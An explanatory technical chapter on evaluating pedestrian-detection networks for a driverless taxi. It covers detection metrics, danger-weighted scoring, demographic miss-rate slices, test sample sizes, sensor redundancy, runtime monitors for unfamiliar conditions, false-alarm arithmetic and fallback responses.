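Jain and colleagues had trained the second network with a weighted loss that counted important values, such as the state of the traffic light, 30 times as much as punctuation and other formatting. At the time of these tests, the network still missed about a third of the red lights in real images. They then trained it further on its most frequent errors and used only its estimate of the free distance to limit a stronger version of the planner. The planner's score rose by 0.3 points on the hard benchmark, which could be due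 to chance, and fell by 2.0 on the ordinary one. If the taxi company used such a check, it would have to set a limit on how often the network that supplies the facts may miss a pedestrian.

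## Testing the trained network

After the taxi company chooses a set of parameters, its test team runs the network on the withheld test set and compares the output with the labels. The team has to decide what counts as an error and how much each error matters. It also needs enough encounters to support a claim as strong as one miss in 10,000.

### What the usual scores measure

A detection network produces boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The team discards boxes below a threshold and matches the rest to the labelled boxes. The usual test for a match is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and many benchmarks require at least 0.5. Suppose a labelled pedestrian is 30 pixels wide, and the network's box has the right size but is 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 20 pixel columns out of 40, so the result is exactly 0.5.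 In the taxi's camera, 10 pixels correspond to 22 centimetres at a distance of 22 metres. A slightly larger shift would count as both a miss and a false alarm, although the taxi would still brake in the same way.

The basic scores are simple fractions:

miss rate = missed pedestrians ÷ all labelled pedestrians

recall = 1 − miss rate

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

Precision falls as false alarms increase. All three scores depend heavily on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured the miss rates of eight detectors at several thresholds. One general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold, 20% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75. A miss rate therefore means little unless the team also gives the threshold that the taxi will use.

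Average precision combines many thresholds in one number. The team lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that step, and adds the results. If a network reaches 50% recall at 100% precision, then 80% at 90%, and finally 90% at 60%, its average precision is

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.83

Mean average precision is the mean of this score over all object classes. It is convenient for comparing networks, but it includes thresholds that the taxi will never use and weights all objects of a class equally, however dangerous it would be to miss them. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) instead calculates recall separately for each level of collision risk. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises misses in zones where a collision is possible, and also accounts for how long the network takes to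 detect an object.

### Weighting errors by danger

Instead of sorting objects into a few levels of risk, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a continuous weight. They use its present distance d, the closest distance r it would reach if it and the car kept their speed and direction, and the time t until then. Each value has a limit (D, R and T), beyond which its score is zero:

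κ_d = 1 − d²/D²

κ_r = 1 − r²/R²

κ_t = 1 − t²/T²

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) × (1 − κ_r) × (1 − κ_t)

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a pedestrian 16 metres away who will come within 12 metres of the taxi in 4 seconds has a weight of 0.94. If the distance between them is growing instead, the last two scores are zero and the weight is 0.36. Weighted recall is roughly the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects. Weighted precision weights false alarms in the same way, so a pedestrian falsely detected in front of the taxi lowers it more than one falsely detected across the square.

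The formula gives an object exactly on a collision course (κ_r = 1) the full weight of 1 at any distance. A pedestrian 500 metres ahead in the middle of the lane would count as much as one right in front of the car, which is the fault that Willers and colleagues found in the ordinary metrics. This fault matters less in the experiment because the nuScenes benchmark includes only objects within 50 metres.

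Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared how well nine detectors found cars, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, the weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one for 567 combinations. When the allowed distance was four metres, it differed for 1,425. Several of the detectors were almost equally good, so these counts are less significant than they look. In one example, chosen from the settings that changed the ranking most, the detector with the best ordinary score dropped to fourth place, but the weighted scores for second, third and fourth place were 0.8839, 0.8838 and 0.8837.

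#### Errors that last

Weights for single images ignore how long an error lasts. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, follow each error from frame to frame and convert it into braking. For a phantom object at distance R, which the car seems to approach at speed v, the necessary deceleration is

deceleration = v² ÷ [2 × (R − v × delay)]

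Multiplying the average deceleration by the duration of the error gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. At 10 m/s, with a phantom 23 metres ahead and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the deceleration is 2.5 m/s². If the phantom lasts a tenth of a second, the car loses 0.25 m/s, which passengers would hardly notice. If it lasts two seconds with the same average deceleration, the car loses 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues instead record the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss.

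They applied this to three perception systems. These are the results for cars on nuScenes, where an error that lasts for many frames counts once:

| System | Phantom cars | Speed lost to phantoms (m/s) | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but would have caused about 50% more needless braking. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, it would have caused less, at 5,315 m/s compared with 12,025 m/s for CenterPoint, so neither system is better in general. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, did best on phantoms on both datasets but missed the most cars on nuScenes, a trade-off that a single combined score could have hidden.

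The figures for dangerous misses are less reliable. The method's collision check ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their metrics to find errors worth examining, not to certify a system.

Pedestrians are harder to rate than cars because they can turn or stop within a step. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a metric that allows for this uncertainty. The taxi company can also base a score directly on its own requirement by measuring the share of encounters in which the network has not detected the pedestrian by the time she is 22 metres away. The weighted scores still help to compare early versions of the network and choose which errors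 to inspect first.

### Replayed recordings and simulations that react

Engineers can calculate all of these scores by replaying recordings, which is called open-loop testing. They feed stored sensor data to the network, and its output cannot change what happens next. If a new version detects a pedestrian too late, the recorded car still brakes when its driver did. In closed-loop testing, a simulator calculates each new scene from the car's actions, so a late detection leaves the car closer to the pedestrian in the next image and may lead to a simulated collision.

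Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well detection scores predict collisions. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved two versions of each, one halfway through training and one at the end. All 16 networks then drove 36 routes in the CARLA simulator with the same planning software. They calculated the detection scores from logs of these drives and compared them with the number of collisions.

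| Score | Correlation with collisions (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Difference between the end points of planned paths | 0.653 |

The last two scores compare the path the planning software chooses from the network's detections with the path it would choose from the true positions. They predicted collisions worst, although they seem closest to what matters for safety. Ordinary average precision predicted collisions much better than its critics would suggest, and weighting by distance improved it further.

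This result doesn't show which score the taxi company should use for its final choice. Half of the 16 networks had completed only half their training, so the networks probably differed a good deal in quality. The company will be choosing between good networks, and a score that separates good networks from poor ones may not separate two good ones. The result also depends on one planner, which received the lanes and traffic lights directly from the simulator.

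Still, the experiment supports using replay for everyday comparisons of detectors, since calculating the scores took about four minutes per network, while the simulated drives took three days. Replay is less reliable for networks that steer. Schreier and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little or no correlation between how accurately such networks predicted recorded driving and how well they drove in simulation. Researchers studying lane keeping also concluded at first that replay was unsuitable for safety tests, but a later replication found closer agreement. A company with an end-to-end system would therefore need far more closed-loop testing than one with a separate pedestrian detector.

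### Slices

A network can have a good overall score and still detect one group of people badly. To find such groups, the team calculates the miss rate for slices, which are subsets of the test data whose examples share a property. Suppose an early version of the taxi's network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 1%. If 20 of the misses are among the 200 children recorded at night, the miss rate is 10% for these children and 0.8% for everyone else.

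Slices also help when the mix of people in the test set differs from the mix in the city. The team multiplies each slice's miss rate by that slice's share of real encounters, then adds the results to get the overall miss rate. Wiesbrock points out that both testers of the cat-and-dog network could have found the correct accuracy by weighting their results this way.

Small slices give imprecise results. With 20 misses among 200 children, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 6% to 15%. When the team checks many slices, some will look bad by chance. If it compares 100 slices at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect about five false discoveries. It should check a suspicious slice on new recordings before retraining the network.

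#### Age, sex, skin tone and lighting

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the miss rates of eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 real street images. Two people independently labelled the age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. Skin tone labels already existed for one American dataset. In total, there were 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for sex and 3,513 for skin tone. The table contains the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

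| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

Every detector missed significantly more children than adults. The average differences by sex and skin tone were not significant over all images, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. Three detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people. An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite, found that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed.

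The averages don't show that children were at a greater relative disadvantage with the strongest detector than with the weakest. PRNet, the weakest detector for adults, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a rate 1.4 times as high. Cascade RCNN, the strongest, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, a rate more than five times as high. A company improving its network could therefore lower its overall miss rate while the relative disadvantage of children grows.

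Li and colleagues suspect that the detectors miss children because children appear smaller in the images. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so they cannot tell how much is due to size rather than other differences, such as proportions or movement. The cause affects which remedy to try, such as higher image resolution or more recordings of children. The sample is also small. It contains 591 children, and I calculate from the night percentages that only 71 of them appeared in night images. The detectors were pretrained research networks with miss rates too high for a driverless taxi, so the study is a good guide to which slices to test but not to how well current taxis detect children.

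There seems to be no newer replication for age, sex and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined other properties in a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. A program determined each person's posture from the labelled positions of their joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. A person crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side, so the difference affects people especially likely to be in danger. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together.

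When a joint in the lower body was out of sight, the miss rate rose by 21 points on average, compared with 5 points for the eyes, ears or nose. The smaller figure includes people facing away from the camera, whose eyes and nose count as hidden but who are easy to detect. It therefore does not show that the taxi company worries too much about umbrellas, and the company still needs a slice of people whose heads and shoulders are behind something.

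### How many encounters a test needs

Even a test without a single miss is weak evidence if it is short. If the network misses each pedestrian with probability p, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. The team wants a network whose miss rate is at or above the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it sets p to the limit and solves for n:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

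n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule and note that 99.99% confidence would require about 9.2 ÷ p. At one encounter per 100 hours, the taxi's limits lead to these numbers:

| Permitted failures | Encounters without a failure | Hours of driving |
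|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (network, if the lidar brake catches 99% of its misses) | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (network, if the lidar brake catches 90%) | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (whole system) | 300,000 | 30 million |

A hundred test cars, each driving 20 hours a day, would need 150 days to drive 300,000 hours and 41 years to drive 30 million. The encounters also have to be independent, so a hundred frames of the same person count as one encounter, and the labels have to be good enough to show when the network misses someone. After every change to the network, the company has to repeat the driving or run the new version on the old recordings.

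The test is also hard to pass. A network that misses people at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a miss, and one that misses them at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. If the team plans to permit one miss, it needs about 4.7 ÷ p encounters instead of 3 ÷ p.

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, made a similar calculation for deaths. As Gottschalk and colleagues summarise it, a company would need hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres to show that its cars drive better than people. Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much labelling would be needed. They started from one death per 250 million kilometres in Germany and one labelled image for every ten metres. They required the cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers and allotted half of the permitted risk to perception. Even this optimistic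 case required 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, or a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of these figures are guesses, but the estimate would have to be many thousands of times too high for direct testing to be affordable.

### Staged tests and simulation

The company can stage encounters on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen. If each run takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours instead of 300,000 hours. In a worked example, Werling and colleagues at BMW stage their scenario 1,000 times and draw the conditions for each run from a distribution fitted to recordings from customers' cars. They store the sensor data, so they can run later versions of the software on the same encounters.

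Track tests provide convincing evidence about braking distances, but less convincing evidence about how well the network handles variation in pedestrians' appearance, because they use the same few dummies repeatedly. For example, 3,000 runs with five dummies do not provide 3,000 independent samples of pedestrian appearance.

Testing factors in combination can also reveal effects that testing them one at a time misses. Werling and colleagues give an example with four factors that might affect how early a sensor detects another vehicle: its sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the test car and rain. A team first changes one factor at a time, keeping the others at their low setting. Repeating each of the five settings 20 times takes 100 runs and reveals the effects of offset and speed. The team then tries all 16 combinations of high and low settings six times each, for 96 runs. These runs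 also reveal the effect of angle, which the first plan could not have detected because, in the example's artificial data, angle matters only at high speed. The second plan also makes the estimates about a third more precise. For the taxi, rain might similarly cause no problems by day but hide people at night.

Simulation is cheaper still, but engineers use the word for two different things. BMW's simulation draws detection distances from a statistical model and does not render camera images. The injury estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ comes from 100,000 simulated encounters and has a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which covers only the random variation between simulation runs. More runs would narrow the interval but would not correct a wrong assumption in the model. A simulator that renders images can test the network itself, but the team then has to show that the network makes the same errors on rendered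 pedestrians as on real ones.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated encounters by producing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions on the road ÷ probability in the simulation

Suppose children on rainy nights make up 0.1% of the taxi's encounters but 50% of 10,000 simulated ones. Each miss of such a child is given a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If the network misses 50 of them, they add 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall miss rate. With ordinary sampling, the simulation would have contained about ten such children and probably no misses. The weighting also lets the company add rare scenes to a test without biasing the overall miss rate, provided it knows how rare they are.

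The method saves effort only where the team already suspects danger. The other 5,000 encounters in the example have a weight of about 2 each, so a single miss among them would add 20 in 100,000 to the estimate. If there are no misses, the rule of 3 ÷ n shows only that the miss rate in ordinary conditions is probably below 60 in 100,000. Werling and colleagues report no results for importance sampling, but they consider it or a similar method essential when the simulation runs the car's real software, because each run then takes so much computing time.

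### Testing redundant sensors separately

Redundancy promises a much larger saving. If the camera network and the lidar brake fail independently, each may miss up to 1 in 316 pedestrians, because 1/316 × 1/316 is about 1 in 100,000. Gottschalk and colleagues divide the permitted 5% risk of a wrong conclusion between the two tests, which gives

n = −ln(0.025) ÷ 0.00316 ≈ 1,170

encounters without a miss for each layer, instead of 300,000 for the two together.

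The BMW team uses the same idea for its vote between three sensors. It estimates the failure probability of each sensor as

(failures + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

This is the average of all the failure rates that could explain the result, if every rate was equally plausible beforehand. The formula produced the cautious estimates that led to a failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the vote. According to Werling and colleagues, a test of the complete system would have needed about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. But an average is less cautious than a 95% limit. Replacing each sensor's estimate with the upper limit of its 95% interval raises the vote's failure rate to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That is probably too pessimistic, since all three sensors are unlikely to be that bad at once, but it is well above the taxi's limit.

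Independence matters far more than this choice. If two layers each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For two layers that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

The taxi's limit is ten per million, so even a correlation of 0.01 is slightly too high. Such correlations arise easily, because some pedestrians are difficult for every sensor to detect. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, and each layer misses a tenth of the people in those encounters and no one in the rest. Each layer then misses 1 in 1,000 people overall. Even if the layers' errors within the hard encounters are independent, both layers miss the same 100 people per million, which corresponds to a correlation of about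 0.1.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of networks trained for the same task. They varied the training data, the architecture and the initial parameters, but even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.60. A special loss function could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to allow the full reduction in test data.

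The figure of 0.60 does not apply to the taxi, because these experiments used small pictures of letters, digits and everyday objects rather than street scenes. A camera and a lidar also differ much more than two networks that look at the same picture. Still, the results show that training networks separately is not enough to justify assuming that their errors are independent. Researchers are still working out how to measure shared errors in networks that detect objects in street scenes, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new metrics.

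The taxi company could measure how often the lidar brake catches the network's misses. To show with 95% confidence that the brake catches at least 99% of them, the team needs 300 independent misses, all of which the brake catches. If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 300 misses takes 300,000 encounters, the number the company was trying to avoid. The team can provoke misses more quickly on a test track, with low umbrellas and dark coats. But the lidar will detect most of these people easily, so the result will look too good unless conditions that defeat both sensors, such as spray behind a bus, are as common in the staged encounters as they are among the network's misses on the road.

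## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while driving

The company's tests can't cover every condition its taxis will encounter, so it installs runtime monitors, which check during driving whether the taxi is still inside its ODD and whether the rest of the software can rely on the network's output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor compares the driving conditions with the ODD's written limits. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network's output is wrong.

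The taxi needs all three, because any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass:

| Situation | Inside the ODD | Input resembles training data | Output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi takes a wrong turn onto a freeway on a clear day, and its training data include freeways | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rain falls at 6 mm/h, the training images stop at 2.5 mm/h, and the network still detects everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
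| On a dry street, the network misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, although many training images are similar | Yes | Yes | No |

The taxi has to leave the freeway even if its camera network works perfectly, because the company has not tested the rest of the system at freeway speeds.

Researchers often use the term "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that inspect values inside a neural network. Dario and colleagues object that an unusual value may come from an unusual image or from the network's own error, and that an engineer cannot tell which. They would reserve the term for monitors that use only the network's input.

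### Measuring the operating conditions

The simplest ODD monitor reads a sensor, averages the readings over the stated period and compares the average with the limit. The taxi does this for rain and also checks limits that depend on other conditions, such as its lower speed limit in the wet. Near a limit, the outcome could change every few seconds, so engineers usually set a stricter value for resuming service. The taxi might stop when rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h and resume only when it falls below 6 mm/h.

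*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes how to choose what to measure for a self-parking car. The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back to measurable conditions such as fog or low light. A program then refines the limits for these conditions using simulated drives. During driving, a Bayesian network combines the measured conditions with the detector's own uncertainty into one confidence value.

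Engineers should check the learned limits of an operational design domain (ODD) by hand, because the rules can contradict each other. In the published example, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light and visibility, is outside the ODD under one rule but inside it under another.

No ordinary sensor measures conditions such as worn lane markings or temporary roadworks. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested whether vision-language models, networks that process both images and text, can recognise them without special training. The researchers collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. GPT-4o named the right condition for 40% of the photographs when given a plain list of the conditions. Dividing the list among five prompts, each for a different specialty such as signs or weather, raised this to 59%, and adding instructions to reason step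 by step from the visible evidence raised it to 73%. A prompt that told the model to check its own answers did worse than the plain list, at 36%.

The researchers consider 73% too low for a monitor in the car but useful for checking routes in advance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, but both are now old, so current models would probably score higher. Each photograph has only one label, so the test cannot measure how often a model reports a condition that is absent. On another dataset with simpler categories, Gemini found 98% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct. A taxi with such a monitor might often stop for roadworks that do not exist. The best method calls the model five times per image, but speed is less of a problem because the weather hardly changes in ten seconds.

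### Comparing images with the training data

A basic out-of-distribution monitor uses a few statistics of the whole image. Dario and colleagues calculated the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges for every training image. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and marked the extremes as unfamiliar. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls in these extremes. It can detect a dirty camera or bad exposure, but an object such as an umbrella barely changes these statistics.

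Other methods use the network's features, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an image. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so engineers can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. If the features are uncorrelated, a common measure is

distance² = sum of [(feature − training mean) ÷ standard deviation]²

Suppose there are only two features, with training means of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image with features of 7 and 2 has a distance of 2. An image with features of 6 and 2.5 has a distance of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, because the second feature hardly varies in the training data. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features.

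Another option is to draw boxes around clusters of features from correct detections and flag any detection whose features lie outside every box. This is fast, but it only checks detections, so if the network misses the woman with the umbrella, there may be nothing to flag. Distances can also fail in this case, because if the network depends on heads and shoulders, its features for her may look like those of an empty road.

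*TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that detects when a lidar detector misses objects. It tracks the detector's internal values over several frames because detection often deteriorates gradually, for instance as a van blocks more and more of the view of a pedestrian. In tests on nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used a single frame.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

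A simpler approach would be to rely on the confidence the network already gives with each detection. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Engineers can improve calibration after training by using separate data to rescale the confidence values.

Calibration is only an average over the data used to measure it. Suppose 95% of the taxi's detections with a confidence of 0.9 occur in dry weather, and 92% of these are correct. The other 5% occur in rain, and only 52% of these are correct. Together this gives

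0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The network is perfectly calibrated at this confidence overall but badly overconfident in rain. These numbers are illustrative.

Rain that is heavier than any in the training data can make this worse, because training constrains the confidence only near the training examples. Many networks calculate a score s for "pedestrian" and convert it with the formula

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

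In a simple case, the score is a weighted sum of the features. If an unusual image doubles all the features, the score also doubles, say from 2 to 4, and the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the image may be further from anything in the training data. The detector also gives no confidence value for a pedestrian it misses.

#### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can also have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more images does not remove it. For example, a distant figure four pixels wide could be a person or a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of suitable training data, so adding images of umbrellas, for instance, would reduce the model's uncertainty about them.

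An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, can help distinguish them. If p is the probability of a pedestrian according to one network, then

total uncertainty = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p between the networks

When several networks each output a probability p for the same object, their total uncertainty is the sum of two parts. The average of p(1 − p) estimates the uncertainty from noise, and the variance of p across the networks estimates the uncertainty from unfamiliarity. Suppose five networks all give 0.5 for a distant figure. The total is 0.25, all of it from noise. If they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for an unfamiliar shape, the total is again 0.25, but about half of it (0.128) comes from disagreement between the networks. The vehicle should slow down in both cases, but only the second image is a good candidate for the next training set.

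An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use, requires training only one. It runs that network several times, switching off a different random part each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Neither method detects an error that all the versions share. If no training image includes a low umbrella, all five networks may classify the road as empty with high confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues found that separately trained networks make strongly correlated errors, which suggests that this limit is serious.

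### Checking the output itself

Software can also check outputs against rules about how the world behaves, such as the rule that pedestrians do not vanish in the middle of a road. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor based on a similar rule. The detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

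Yang and Wang tested the monitor in 200 simulated runs with CARLA. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. However, Yang and Wang judged the detector by the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the high success rate partly reflects how they defined failure. Because the rule checks consistency, it also cannot help much with someone the network has never detected.

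In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a pedestrian as a statue. This rule would work only in tests, because a monitor in a car cannot check the detector's label against the true one. On the road, the monitor would need independent evidence, such as lidar measurements showing that the object labelled as a statue is walking.

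An automated taxi can check its camera network's detections against its lidar data. Software projects each group of lidar points into the camera image and looks for a matching detection. If an object about the size of a person is moving towards the taxi's lane and the camera network detects nothing there, the taxi can slow down without first identifying the object. The check fails if spray prevents both sensors from detecting the object.

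### How much the monitors catch

Dario and colleagues compared three simple monitors for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, the out-of-distribution monitor used the four image statistics, and the out-of-model-scope monitor used boxes around features. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. All figures in the table are shares of those images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong outputs that a monitor would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

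| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but only by rejecting about 41% of the images. Only the feature-based monitor did clearly better than chance. This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which should reject forbidden conditions even when the detector works well in them.

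The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. With slight random noise, the monitor based on image statistics rejected 99.8% of the images, including all those that produced wrong outputs, while the feature monitor detected only about an eighth of the errors. With moderate frosted blur, the image-statistics monitor detected less than a sixth of the errors. The experiment supports using different kinds of monitor together, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. Better monitors than these exist, and results may differ for street scenes.

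### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a test can make a taxi unusable. At ten checks a second, a monitor performs 36,000 checks an hour. If each has a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁴, the result is

36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6 false alarms per hour

A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have 3,600 a day. If the company accepts one false alarm per 100 hours, or ten a day for the fleet, the permitted probability per check is

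1 ÷ (100 × 36,000) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but they note that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs. If each run lasted one minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour.

False alarms may outnumber real ones even at a rate of one per 100 hours. If a taxi meets dangerous unfamiliar conditions once per 1,000 hours, only one alarm in 11 is real, and the people who handle the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

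#### What persistence costs

The usual remedy is to act only if an alarm persists for several checks. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would be enough, because the probability would fall to 10⁻⁸. But the same puddle or reflection is still there a tenth of a second later, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. Write q for the probability that a false alarm continues to the next check. The number of false alarms that last at least k checks is then

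3.6 × (1 − q) × q^(k − 1) per hour

The table shows how long an alarm must persist to reach the target of one per 100 hours.

| Chance that a false alarm continues | Checks in a row | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 50% | 9 | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| 90% | about 35 | 3.4 s | 47 m |

These delays assume that every check raises an alarm when there is a real problem. If only 80% of checks do, getting nine alarms in a row takes 32 checks on average, or more than three seconds.

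A three-second delay hardly matters for fog, which usually thickens over minutes, but it makes a monitor for missed pedestrians useless, because the taxi has to detect a pedestrian from at least 22 metres away. The company should therefore decide separately for each monitor how long a signal must persist before the monitor responds. Where waiting would be unsafe, the company needs a better signal or a mild response, such as lifting off the accelerator.

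Software can also add up evidence over time instead of counting consecutive alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for networks that predict where other road users will go. The car can easily monitor their errors because it observes moments later where everyone went. The method treats an unfamiliar scene as a change in the distribution of these errors. In the classic version of this kind of change detection, a running total rises after errors typical of unfamiliar scenes, falls after ordinary ones and never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. A single ordinary error lowers the total a little instead of restarting the count.

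This reduces the conflict between detecting quickly and avoiding false alarms but does not remove it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) measures false alarms by the mean time to a false alarm and speed by the worst-case average delay, and notes that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

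An alarm improves safety only if the car has a suitable response. Slowing down is the least disruptive response, so a false alarm then does little harm. With the taxi's braking values, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from about 22 metres to 10. If the main network is unreliable, a simpler backup system can also take over the driving.

Handing over to a person works only if someone is ready to drive. If the driver of a Level 3 car takes ten seconds to respond at 50 km/h, the car travels 139 metres and must drive itself safely over that distance. A driverless taxi can instead contact a remote operator, who may recognise at once that the strange object ahead is a carnival float. But even a five-second connection is too slow to prevent a collision, so remote help suits a taxi that is already stationary or moving slowly.

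As a last resort, the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in its lane or driving to the kerb. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates how safe the vehicle is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A taxi that stops on a tram track or just beyond a bend has reached this condition but may be in more danger than before.

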